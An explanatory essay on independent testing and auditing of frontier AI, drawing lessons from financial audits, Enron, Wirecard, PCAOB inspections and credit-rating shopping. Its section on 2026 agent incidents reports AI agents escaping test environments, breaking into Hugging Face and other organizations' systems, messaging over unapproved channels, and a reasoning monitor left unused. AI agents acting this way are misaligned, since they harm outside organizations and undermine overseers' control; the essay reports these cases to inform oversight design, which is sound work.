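# Third-party testing of AI systems and the prospects for common standards

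## What third-party testing is and why developers' own tests are not enough

In third-party testing, someone independent of both the developer and the customer checks an AI system or the company that develops it. The tester may be a government institute, a nonprofit research group, a commercial laboratory or an audit firm. Some tests involve questioning a finished model for a few days, while others take months and draw on company records and interviews with staff. The testing is meant to let people who cannot examine the system themselves (users, insurers, investors, lawmakers) rely on a claim about it.

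Outside laboratories routinely test electrical goods, outside accountants examine company books, and inspectors visit food plants. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Some of them work for organizations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in the matter. But the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier developers"), gives a similar description of the field. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls the supply of outside assessors "relatively nascent" and says few organizations can do the work rigorously and securely.

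### Terms and roles

A first-party check is one the maker carries out on its own product. A second-party check comes from the buyer or user, such as a bank that tries out a chatbot before signing a contract. A third-party check comes from someone who belongs to neither side. An assessor hired by the developer is still usually called a third party, although the fee may weaken its independence.

An *evaluation* measures what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as how many of 50 hacking exercises a model completes. In an *audit*, an assessor checks claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An auditor might ask whether the developer ran all 50 exercises, whether the exercises measure what the developer says they measure, and whether the developer then followed its own release policy. An audit can include evaluations, but an evaluation alone produces only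 a measurement. *Certification* is an assessor's formal statement that a product or organization meets a standard. *Accreditation* is a separate body's finding that the assessor is competent and impartial. *Conformity assessment*, a term common in European law, covers any procedure for showing that a product or organization meets set requirements, including procedures the maker performs alone. *Assurance* is the justified confidence that all these processes are meant to produce.

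An electric kettle shows how the roles fit together. A standards body publishes safety requirements for kettles. An accreditation body inspects a laboratory and confirms that it can perform the tests. The manufacturer submits its kettle to the laboratory for testing. The shop, the insurer and the buyer rely on the result without needing to understand electrical insulation.

For frontier AI, much of this chain is missing, and the developer often fills several of the roles. It writes the safety policy that others judge it against and picks the assessor. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program for AI auditors and, above it, an "auditor of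 auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States.

The word "standard" also covers several things.

| What the standard governs | What it settles | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | How to measure | Which tasks, how many attempts, how to score them |
| Acceptable result | What is good enough | The share of dangerous requests a model may answer before release |
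| Company management | How the developer must run itself | Who must hear of a warning sign, and who can stop a test |
| Assessor competence | Who may do the checking | Expertise, secure facilities, financial independence |

People can agree on one of these and still disagree on the others. Laboratories in two countries can measure lead in drinking water by the same procedure while their governments set different limits. Similarly, two AI institutes could agree on how to measure a model's hacking skill but disagree about what level is acceptable.

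The strength of a test also depends on what the tester can access. With *black-box access*, the tester sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, much as a customer would. This can prove that a model sometimes does something harmful, but it is weak evidence that the model never will, and it reveals nothing about models that a company uses only internally. Deeper access can include the model's internals, training processes, governance records and staff.

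A test result also depends on the *harness*, meaning the tools, prompts, memory and budget that the tester gives the model. A model may succeed at a task with a web browser, a long memory and a large budget but fail with only a text box, so a score means little without a description of the harness.

### The case against relying on developers' own tests

A developer that tests its own model also decides whether to sell it. A bad result may hold up a release while a competitor ships, and the staff who interpret the result know this. This pressure can matter even if nobody lies, because many results are ambiguous and someone must decide whether a score just below a danger threshold calls for more tests or for a launch. The NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, warned that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would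 be. It quoted a comment from the engineering association IEEE that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". Outside review does not solve the problem by itself, though. The energy company Enron had an outside auditor when it collapsed in 2001.

Blind spots are a separate problem, because they would remain even in a company under no commercial pressure. A team that did not think of a failure while training a model will probably not think of it while writing the tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, offers some support for this. It reports that outsiders who rerun a developer's evaluation often find subtle but important issues, such as mistakes in how the developer implemented the test or results that change with small changes in the wording of a prompt.

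Developers can also choose which results to publish, so one that runs twenty tests might report only twelve. Brundage and colleagues note that published information rarely includes the precise test conditions or enough detail for a reader to judge whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Compulsory publication is not an easy remedy. NTIA recorded an objection from BSA, a software industry group, that companies forced to publish their internal assessments would examine themselves less thoroughly. Some details should also stay secret, such as how a company protects a model from theft. Both points are reasons for a third party to review the confidential material and publish a conclusion, roughly as a financial auditor does.

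Developers' reports would be hard to compare even if they were complete and honest. If one company gives its model ten attempts at each task and another gives its model one, their scores do not show which model is more capable. Outside assessors' results can be hard to compare too, since the Forum notes that their research designs also differ because they lack technical standards. Third-party testing makes comparison possible only if one assessor tests several models in the same way, or if several assessors agree on a method.

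This leaves buyers unable to tell careful developers from careless ones. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in the used-car market in 1970. When buyers cannot recognize a good car, they will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell. A developer that spends heavily on safety tests faces a similar problem if a rival can publish an equally reassuring document for much less. Careful developers therefore have their own reasons to want a credible outside check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly called for third-party testing of frontier systems in March 2024.

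### What a pass is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 AI systems have a serious defect. The developer's own test passes 90% of the defective systems and all of the sound ones. A stricter, independent test passes 30% of the defective systems and 95% of the sound ones.

| Out of 100 systems | Developer's test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Defective systems that pass (of 20) | 18 | 6 |
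| Sound systems that pass (of 80) | 80 | 76 |
| All systems that pass | 98 | 82 |
| Chance that a system that passed is defective | 18/98, about 18% | 6/82, about 7% |

Before any test, a buyer faces a 20% chance of a defect. A pass on the developer's test lowers that to about 18%, too small a drop to be of much use to the buyer. A pass on the independent test lowers it to about 7%. However, the independent test is stricter and also fails four sound systems, more than a fifth of the 18 systems that fail it.

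The developer's test still has some use in this example. It fails only two systems, but both are defective, so a failure is conclusive. Bad news from a developer about its own product is credible, much more so than good news.

The gain also comes entirely from the difference in pass rates. If an outside firm reran the developer's test and got the same results, the buyer would still be at 18%. A tester's independence helps only to the extent that it leads to a different or better-run test.

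It is hard to measure how often defective frontier models pass their tests, because a defect that every test missed is found only later, if at all. Several such defects were found in the summer of 2026.

### The 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system and said the company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face's report the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July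 21.

OpenAI had earlier warning signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission and exchange messages through an unapproved channel as early as late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand the significance of that activity, and the company restarted its tests. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company later estimated that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

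Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated the models' behavior. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported METR's finding that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had traded more than 70,000 messages and files. The scale was much larger than people had believed. METR worked with only some of OpenAI's data, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story.

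Stanciuc (2026) described another case in early September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Researchers had found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents left on a German programming wiki in May and June. According to the story KSL carried, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident until Reuters made it public. This is the plainest example of selective reporting in the episode, and it came within weeks of a long and fairly candid public account of the Hugging Face break-in.

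OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the unauthorized access.

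Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, from January, because its search had overlooked a set of runs. Staff found those runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR's outside investigation had started. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its staff had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within bounds. This gap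 in its testing is a blind spot of the kind described above, and the company deserves credit for publishing it.

Outside testers were also involved in the summer's incidents. Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, had built the environment in Anthropic's three July cases, and the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported an incident of its own on August 4, in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions online after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

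An outside test before release might not have prevented these events. Some of the models were never meant for release, and OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when its researchers added the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT product. An outsider with black-box access to that product would probably have seen little. The incidents are a better reason to check how a company runs its internal tests, who hears about warning signs and what the company discloses. Brundage and colleagues had argued in January 2026, for similar reasons, that audits should cover the whole organization, including its internal use of models. The known cases are also a poor guide to how common such events are, because they come from companies that looked for them or whose incidents were discovered by others.

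### The developers' reply

Frontier developers answer that nobody knows a system as well as the people who built it. The Forum says third-party assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". Its report lists three ways outsiders can help. They can confirm the developer's work, for example by checking whether a test of dangerous biological knowledge measures more than general microbiology. They can try their own methods, including attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. They can also supply expertise the company lacks, which matters most in highly specialized or classified fields.

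There are also practical arguments for relying on developers' own tests. To rerun a test properly, an assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the prompts and scoring rules, which developers find difficult to provide. Large reruns take time and computing power, disclosing some methods would reveal trade secrets, and a model may give different answers to the same question. In 2024, NTIA accepted that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones and treated them as the natural starting point for outside work, but it still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient.

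The summer's events support part of the reply. Hugging Face could describe its intruder but not identify it, and only OpenAI could trace the activity to its own models. Only Anthropic had the transcripts that contained evidence of its incidents. But inside knowledge is of limited use when the team that has it doesn't share it, as happened at OpenAI in May.

The main disagreement in this debate is over who controls external testing. Hardly anyone wants to abolish internal testing, so the claim that outsiders can only complement it settles less than it seems to. The Forum would have developers bring in assessors at the times and depths that the developers judge most useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, under standard terms that stop a company from seeking out a lenient one. If the developer chooses the assessor, the timing and the questions,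 most of the objections to self-testing still apply, though less strongly.

Taking control away from developers does not guarantee a good result either. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, surveys proposals that range from audits of particular uses to a government body that approves systems before release. It warns that a badly designed regime could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, whose audit requirement appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

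## How company accounts are audited

Many proposals for AI audits borrow from the audit of company accounts. Since the 1930s, US law has required companies that sell shares to the public to hire independent accountants, so the practice has a long record, including some major failures. Unlike AI testing, financial auditing also has a regulator that inspects the auditors and publishes how often their work falls short.

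### Rules for reporting and rules for checking

Two sets of standards apply to company accounts. *Accounting standards* govern how a company reports its finances. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription on January 1 and collects all $3 million that day. Under accounting standards, it would normally report about $1 million as revenue in the first year, because it still owes the customer two more years of service. *Auditing standards* govern how an outsider checks that figure, for example whether to read the contract or ask the customer to confirm it.

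An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts follow the accounting standards. Without those standards, an auditor could still look for forged invoices, but would have no basis for judging whether a reported figure should be $1 million or $3 million. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting standards, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the auditing standards for listed companies. Many other countries use international standards, which still differ from the American ones in places.

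### The steps of an audit

The audit committee, a group of board members who do not manage the company, appoints the auditor. In the United States, the committee also sets the auditor's fee, which the company pays, and settles disagreements between the auditor and management.

The auditor then plans the work by learning how the company makes money and where its accounts are most likely to be wrong. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 12*, since renumbered AS 2110, this includes studying the company's industry, its regulators and the way it measures its own performance. The auditor also considers whether changes since last year have created new risks. For instance, a new bonus scheme tied to sales gives managers a reason to record sales early.

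The auditor next examines the company's *internal controls*, its safeguards against error and fraud. One common control is a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also send it. The auditor checks whether the control would work if staff followed it, and then whether they did follow it, perhaps by picking 25 payments from different months and looking for two names on each. If the controls are reliable, the auditor can check fewer individual figures later.

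The auditor of a large company checks a sample of its invoices rather than every one. For each sampled sale, the auditor might compare the entry in the accounts with the contract and the delivery record, or ask the customer to confirm the sale. Banks confirm cash balances. Evidence from outside the company is usually stronger than evidence from inside it, provided that the auditor sends the request and receives the reply directly, so that managers can't forge it. Some figures, such as the share of customers who will never pay, are estimates, and the auditor has to judge whether management's assumptions are reasonable.

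An audit ends with a published opinion. An *unqualified* or "clean" opinion means that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. A *qualified* opinion means that the auditor accepts the accounts except for a specified problem. An *adverse* opinion means that the accounts as a whole are misleading, and a *disclaimer* means that the auditor declines to give an opinion, usually for lack of evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, generally does not accept accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion. Companies therefore tend to correct the errors that auditors find before publishing their accounts, and outsiders rarely see the uncorrected version.

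### Materiality and audit risk

Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors, which they call *material*. A common starting threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $10 million for a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million. In a bulletin printed in the Federal Register (1999), SEC staff accepted 5% as a "rule of thumb", but only as a first step. A $3 million error at the same company could still be material if it hid a missed profit forecast or let executives collect a bonus. Auditors also plan their tests around a lower figure, perhaps $7 million, so that small errors do not add up to more than $10 million unnoticed.

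*Audit risk*, as PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 8* defines it, is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Auditors commonly break it down like this:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor can only assess the first two, because they belong to the company, but can lower detection risk by doing more or better work.

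Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5%, and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. The highest acceptable detection risk is then 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125, or 12.5%. Out of 100 companies like this one, 40 would give the auditor accounts with a material error. At that detection risk, the auditor's tests would find 35 of those errors and miss five.

A sampling example shows how this changes the amount of work. Say the company's books show that customers owe it $400 million, and $10 million of that is fictitious. An auditor who picks dollars at random from the total and traces each to a real customer has a 2.5% chance of hitting a fictitious dollar on each pick. The chance that *n* picks all miss is about 0.975 to the power *n*. With the same 5% target and 80% inherent risk, the auditor would need these samples:

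| Control risk | Acceptable detection risk | Picks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (good controls) | 25% | 55 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 83 |
| 100% (no useful controls) | 6.25% | 110 |

The table follows the principle in the PCAOB's *AS 1101* that a higher risk of misstatement calls for a lower detection risk. Its figures are less precise than they look, because nobody measures an inherent risk of 80%, and many auditors just rate risks as high, medium or low. Multiplying the three figures also works badly when one person can raise all of them at once. A dishonest finance chief can invent a sale, override the control that should have stopped it and forge the letter the auditor asks to see.

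### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy company in Houston, kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships, some run by its own finance chief. Accounting practice at the time let a company leave such a partnership off its books if outside investors supplied as little as 3% of the partnership's capital. At least one of Enron's partnerships did not meet even that requirement. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts year after year.

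Andersen earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for the audit and another $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from Enron matters in early 2001. That November, Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

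Andersen employees had meanwhile shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, too late to save the firm. The fees are the best-known part of the explanation, but the reporting rules were also weak. Even a more independent auditor would have had to apply the 3% threshold.

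Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. Until then, US audit firms had largely policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register audit firms, set auditing standards, inspect audits and punish violations. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget and rules. The board is funded by fees, mostly from the listed companies whose auditors it oversees, so it does not depend on the audit firms for money.

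The act also made auditors more independent of their clients. An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or run its internal audit department, because the firm would later be checking its own work. Tax advice remains legal if the audit committee approves it in advance. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, although the firm can keep the client for decades. A firm also temporarily loses the right to audit a company if a member of its audit team becomes that company's finance chief.

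Managers also took on new duties. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts, and management must report each year on whether the company's internal controls work. At larger companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls.

Auditors still breach the independence rules. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), the most common breaches concerned advance approval by audit committees and the firm's financial and business relationships. The PCAOB adds that a breach does not necessarily mean the auditor lacked objectivity.

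### Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor failed for years at one of the simplest auditing tasks, checking that cash exists. Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts controlled by a trustee. EY, one of the four remaining giant firms, gave Wirecard's accounts clean opinions through 2018. According to the *Financial Times*, EY relied for several years on documents from the trustee and Wirecard without asking the bank in Singapore directly.

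Outsiders had warned of problems at Wirecard long before it collapsed. The *Financial Times* published evidence of false sales in 2019, and Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard's supervisory board eventually hired KPMG to investigate, and KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify large parts of the business. In June, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, banks in the Philippines said the supporting documents were forged, and Wirecard filed for insolvency.

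Sarbanes-Oxley did not cover Wirecard, but Germany had its own public oversight of auditors, and EU law limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other major institutions. New rules might not have helped, since auditors already knew that a bank's direct confirmation is better evidence than a trustee's letter. KPMG had the advantage of starting with a specific suspicion and having no earlier opinions of its own to defend.

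### How often inspectors find a deficient audit

PCAOB staff inspect audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2025 they reviewed parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found 23% deficient (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The rate was 38% in 2024 and, by an earlier PCAOB count, 46% in 2023.

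| Type of audit firm | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. The two next-largest networks did much worse than the Big Four in inspections by the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with deficiency rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

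"Deficient" here means that the auditor had not gathered enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion when it signed. The accounts may still be correct. Inspectors often cannot tell whether they are, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public filings but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. At KPMG, eight of the 64 audits that inspectors reviewed were deficient, but the PCAOB did not class any of the eight as having an incorrect opinion. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own association, stresses that inspections are not meant to assess a firm as a whole.

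The percentages also come from samples that are not typical of all audits. At KPMG, inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits because they looked risky, 12 at random and four for special topics. All eight deficient audits came from the risky group. That is mildly reassuring about KPMG's other audits, but 12 is a very small random sample. If a fifth of all KPMG's audits were deficient, there would still be about a 7% chance of finding none in a random sample of 12.

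In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, questions the sudden improvement. He calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been between 14% and 17%, not 8%, if the recent trend had continued. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years. Firms can privately challenge draft findings before publication, and Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of them. He notes that the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, and that the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. He concedes that he is speculating about a confidential process.

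Some of the evidence fits his theory badly. The board's full figures for 2025, published in October after he wrote, show an even steeper fall among the yearly-inspected firms outside the big networks, and those firms have much less political influence. Special treatment for the Big Four would not explain that, although a general loosening might. Inspectors may also have changed how they chose audits, but at KPMG the split between risky, random and special-topic audits was the same in both years. According to Jha, PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis said the board was still working out what had caused the improvement.

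Another, older complaint is that inspectors concentrate on paperwork and neglect whether audits catch serious problems. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), a law firm's newsletter for audit firms, summarizes this argument as made by Christina Ho, a former board member. She notes that deficiency rates rose while companies corrected their published accounts less and less often. If deficient audits regularly let serious errors through, one would expect more corrections, unless the errors stayed hidden.

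### The board's legal position

The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit corporation with the power to punish, a combination that opponents have attacked for years. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on removing the board's members but left the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in force (SEC, *Statement on the Supreme Court's Decision in FEF v. PCAOB*, 2010). The SEC can now dismiss members at will, which makes the board less independent of whichever party controls the SEC.

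In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have moved the board's work into the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the move was a policy change that did not belong in a budget bill, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*, and the final law left it out. Ho still favors such a transfer.

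Auditors have also challenged the PCAOB in court, and Thomson Reuters' *After Jarkesy, Three Auditor Suits Test the PCAOB's Enforcement Powers* describes three such cases. In *Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), lawyers from the New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA) argue that the board's disciplinary process denies people a jury trial and lets private actors use government power without proper supervision. The board responds in *Defendants Memorandum in Support of Its Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that the SEC lawfully appoints its hearing officers and that the claims about private power fail. King & Spalding's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge to PCAOB* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in one case that the accountant who brought it could not stay anonymous. The ruling did not decide the constitutional questions.

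So the board keeps its powers for now, but it has used them less. It brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In June 2026 it proposed relaxing a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work, before the standard had taken effect. But in November it created five new enforcement units, including one named "super intelligence", according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (2026).

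### What an audit promises

In a clean opinion, the auditor gives *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Many people take it to mean more than this, that the company is honest and in good health. The difference is known as the *expectations gap*.

Much of the confusion about audits concerns fraud. SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* states that auditors must consider fraud and seek reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from fraud or honest error. But if an employee steals $200,000 a year from the company with a $200 million profit, the theft is far below the $10 million threshold, and the auditor could miss it without breaking any rule. An honest company with accurate accounts can also go bankrupt. US auditors must consider whether there is substantial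 doubt that the company can survive another year, but they do not judge its strategy.

The accounting researcher Brenda Porter argued in 1993 that the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do has three causes: the public sometimes expects things that no audit could deliver at a sensible price, the standards sometimes require too little, and auditors sometimes fail to do what the standards already require. Explaining audits better helps only with unrealistic expectations, and it was reasonable for Wirecard's investors to expect EY to check with the bank.

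### What carries over to AI

The tests of internal controls probably carry over best to AI. An auditor could look for lapses like OpenAI's missed warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in by picking 25 past warnings at random and checking who received each one and what they did about it. This would not require agreement on how dangerous a model is.

Independence rules also carry over fairly easily to AI. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. The PCAOB's handling of weaknesses in an audit firm's quality controls could be useful too. By law, the board keeps such criticisms secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed them by then. An AI company might accept a similar arrangement for security flaws that would help an attacker if published immediately, although AI systems can change a lot in a year.

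The audit opinion itself is harder to copy for AI. Accountants express everything in dollars, so they can add up unlike things, such as factories and unpaid bills, and compare an error with the company's profit. AI safety has no such unit. If a model gives useful help with 2% of dangerous chemistry requests, there is no agreed total to compare that with, and one useful answer about a nerve agent may matter more than a thousand about fireworks. An auditor could still check whether a developer met its own published limit, but the developer would then have written both the report and the rules for it.

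Another difficulty is that a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards the day after a test. A company's accounts, by contrast, cover a year that has ended, and later sales do not change what it earned in that year. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, that findings lapse automatically when those conditions change, and that new reviews follow major releases or serious incidents. A periodic audit would still suit matters that change more slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions.

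Financial auditors can also check a company's accounts against outside records. They can ask customers what they owe and banks what they hold, although EY was slow to do so. An AI developer holds most of the evidence about its own models, and outsiders such as Hugging Face have records only of what reached them. AI testers also have no complete list of cases to sample from. The 110 selections in the earlier example work because the $400 million is a fixed total and every dollar in it has the same chance of being selected. A model that refuses 110 dangerous requests may still comply with the next one if someone words it in a way the testers didn't consider.

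## Who pays the assessor and who sets the test

A company's board picks its auditor, and the company pays the fee. Bond issuers choose and pay for their credit ratings in much the same way. The Federal Reserve runs the annual stress test of large US banks, so the banks have no say in who tests them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred factories, then measured the factories' pollution.

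| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who designs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | The borrower | The borrower | The rating agency |
| US bank stress test | Nobody, since the law names the Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve, which charges large banks a compulsory supervision fee | The Federal Reserve |
| Gujarat audit, old system | The factory | The factory | The state |
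| Gujarat audit, in the experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The state |

### Credit ratings

To get a rating, a borrower (the *issuer*) applies to an agency, usually Moody's, S&P or Fitch, and hands over its accounts and often its confidential plans. A committee at the agency then votes on a grade, from AAA for the safest bonds down to D for those in default. Until the early 1970s investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' manuals, but subscribers could easily pass a rating on to people who had not paid. The agencies began charging issuers instead.

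An issuer that dislikes one credit rating agency's view can try another. Before 2008, a bank arranging a mortgage-backed security would commonly show the deal to several agencies, hear their preliminary views and pay in full only those whose ratings it used. Investors did not learn about the other agencies' views.

Shopping of this kind inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies are each equally likely, independently, to grade a bond one notch too high, correctly or one notch too low, and the issuer publishes only the highest grade. The published grade is too high if at least one agency's is, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. It is too low only if all three are, which happens about 4% of the time. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made a version of this argument in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), and added that issuers gain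 more from shopping when products are complicated, because agencies disagree more about them.

To create a mortgage-backed security, an arranger pooled thousands of home loans and sold the right to the repayments in slices. The bottom slice absorbed losses first, so the top slice could earn an AAA rating even when many of the loans were poor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

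The downgrades make the eventual losses look worse than they were. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) found in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* that AAA securities built directly from home loans had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. The ratings of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged slices of other securities, are harder to excuse. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the AAA slice larger than its own model supported. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's AA standard.

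In their defense, the agencies say they depend on their reputation. If investors knew that an agency sold good grades, they would ignore its ratings and issuers would stop buying them, and no single client's fee is worth that loss. This is plausible for ordinary corporate bonds, where an agency has thousands of clients. But a fairly small number of banks arranged most of the mortgage securities, and each brought many deals. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

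The rating agencies provide a cleaner test because they began charging corporate issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that S&P gave lower grades than Moody's to the same bonds while investors were paying S&P. The difference disappeared after S&P also began charging issuers.

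Damage to their reputations should also have lost the agencies business after 2008. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. Yet the big three continued to issue more than 90% of outstanding ratings, by the SEC's count. Many investment funds' own rules require ratings, and there are few other agencies to choose from. The way agencies are paid explains only part of the failure. In their models, the agencies greatly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake.

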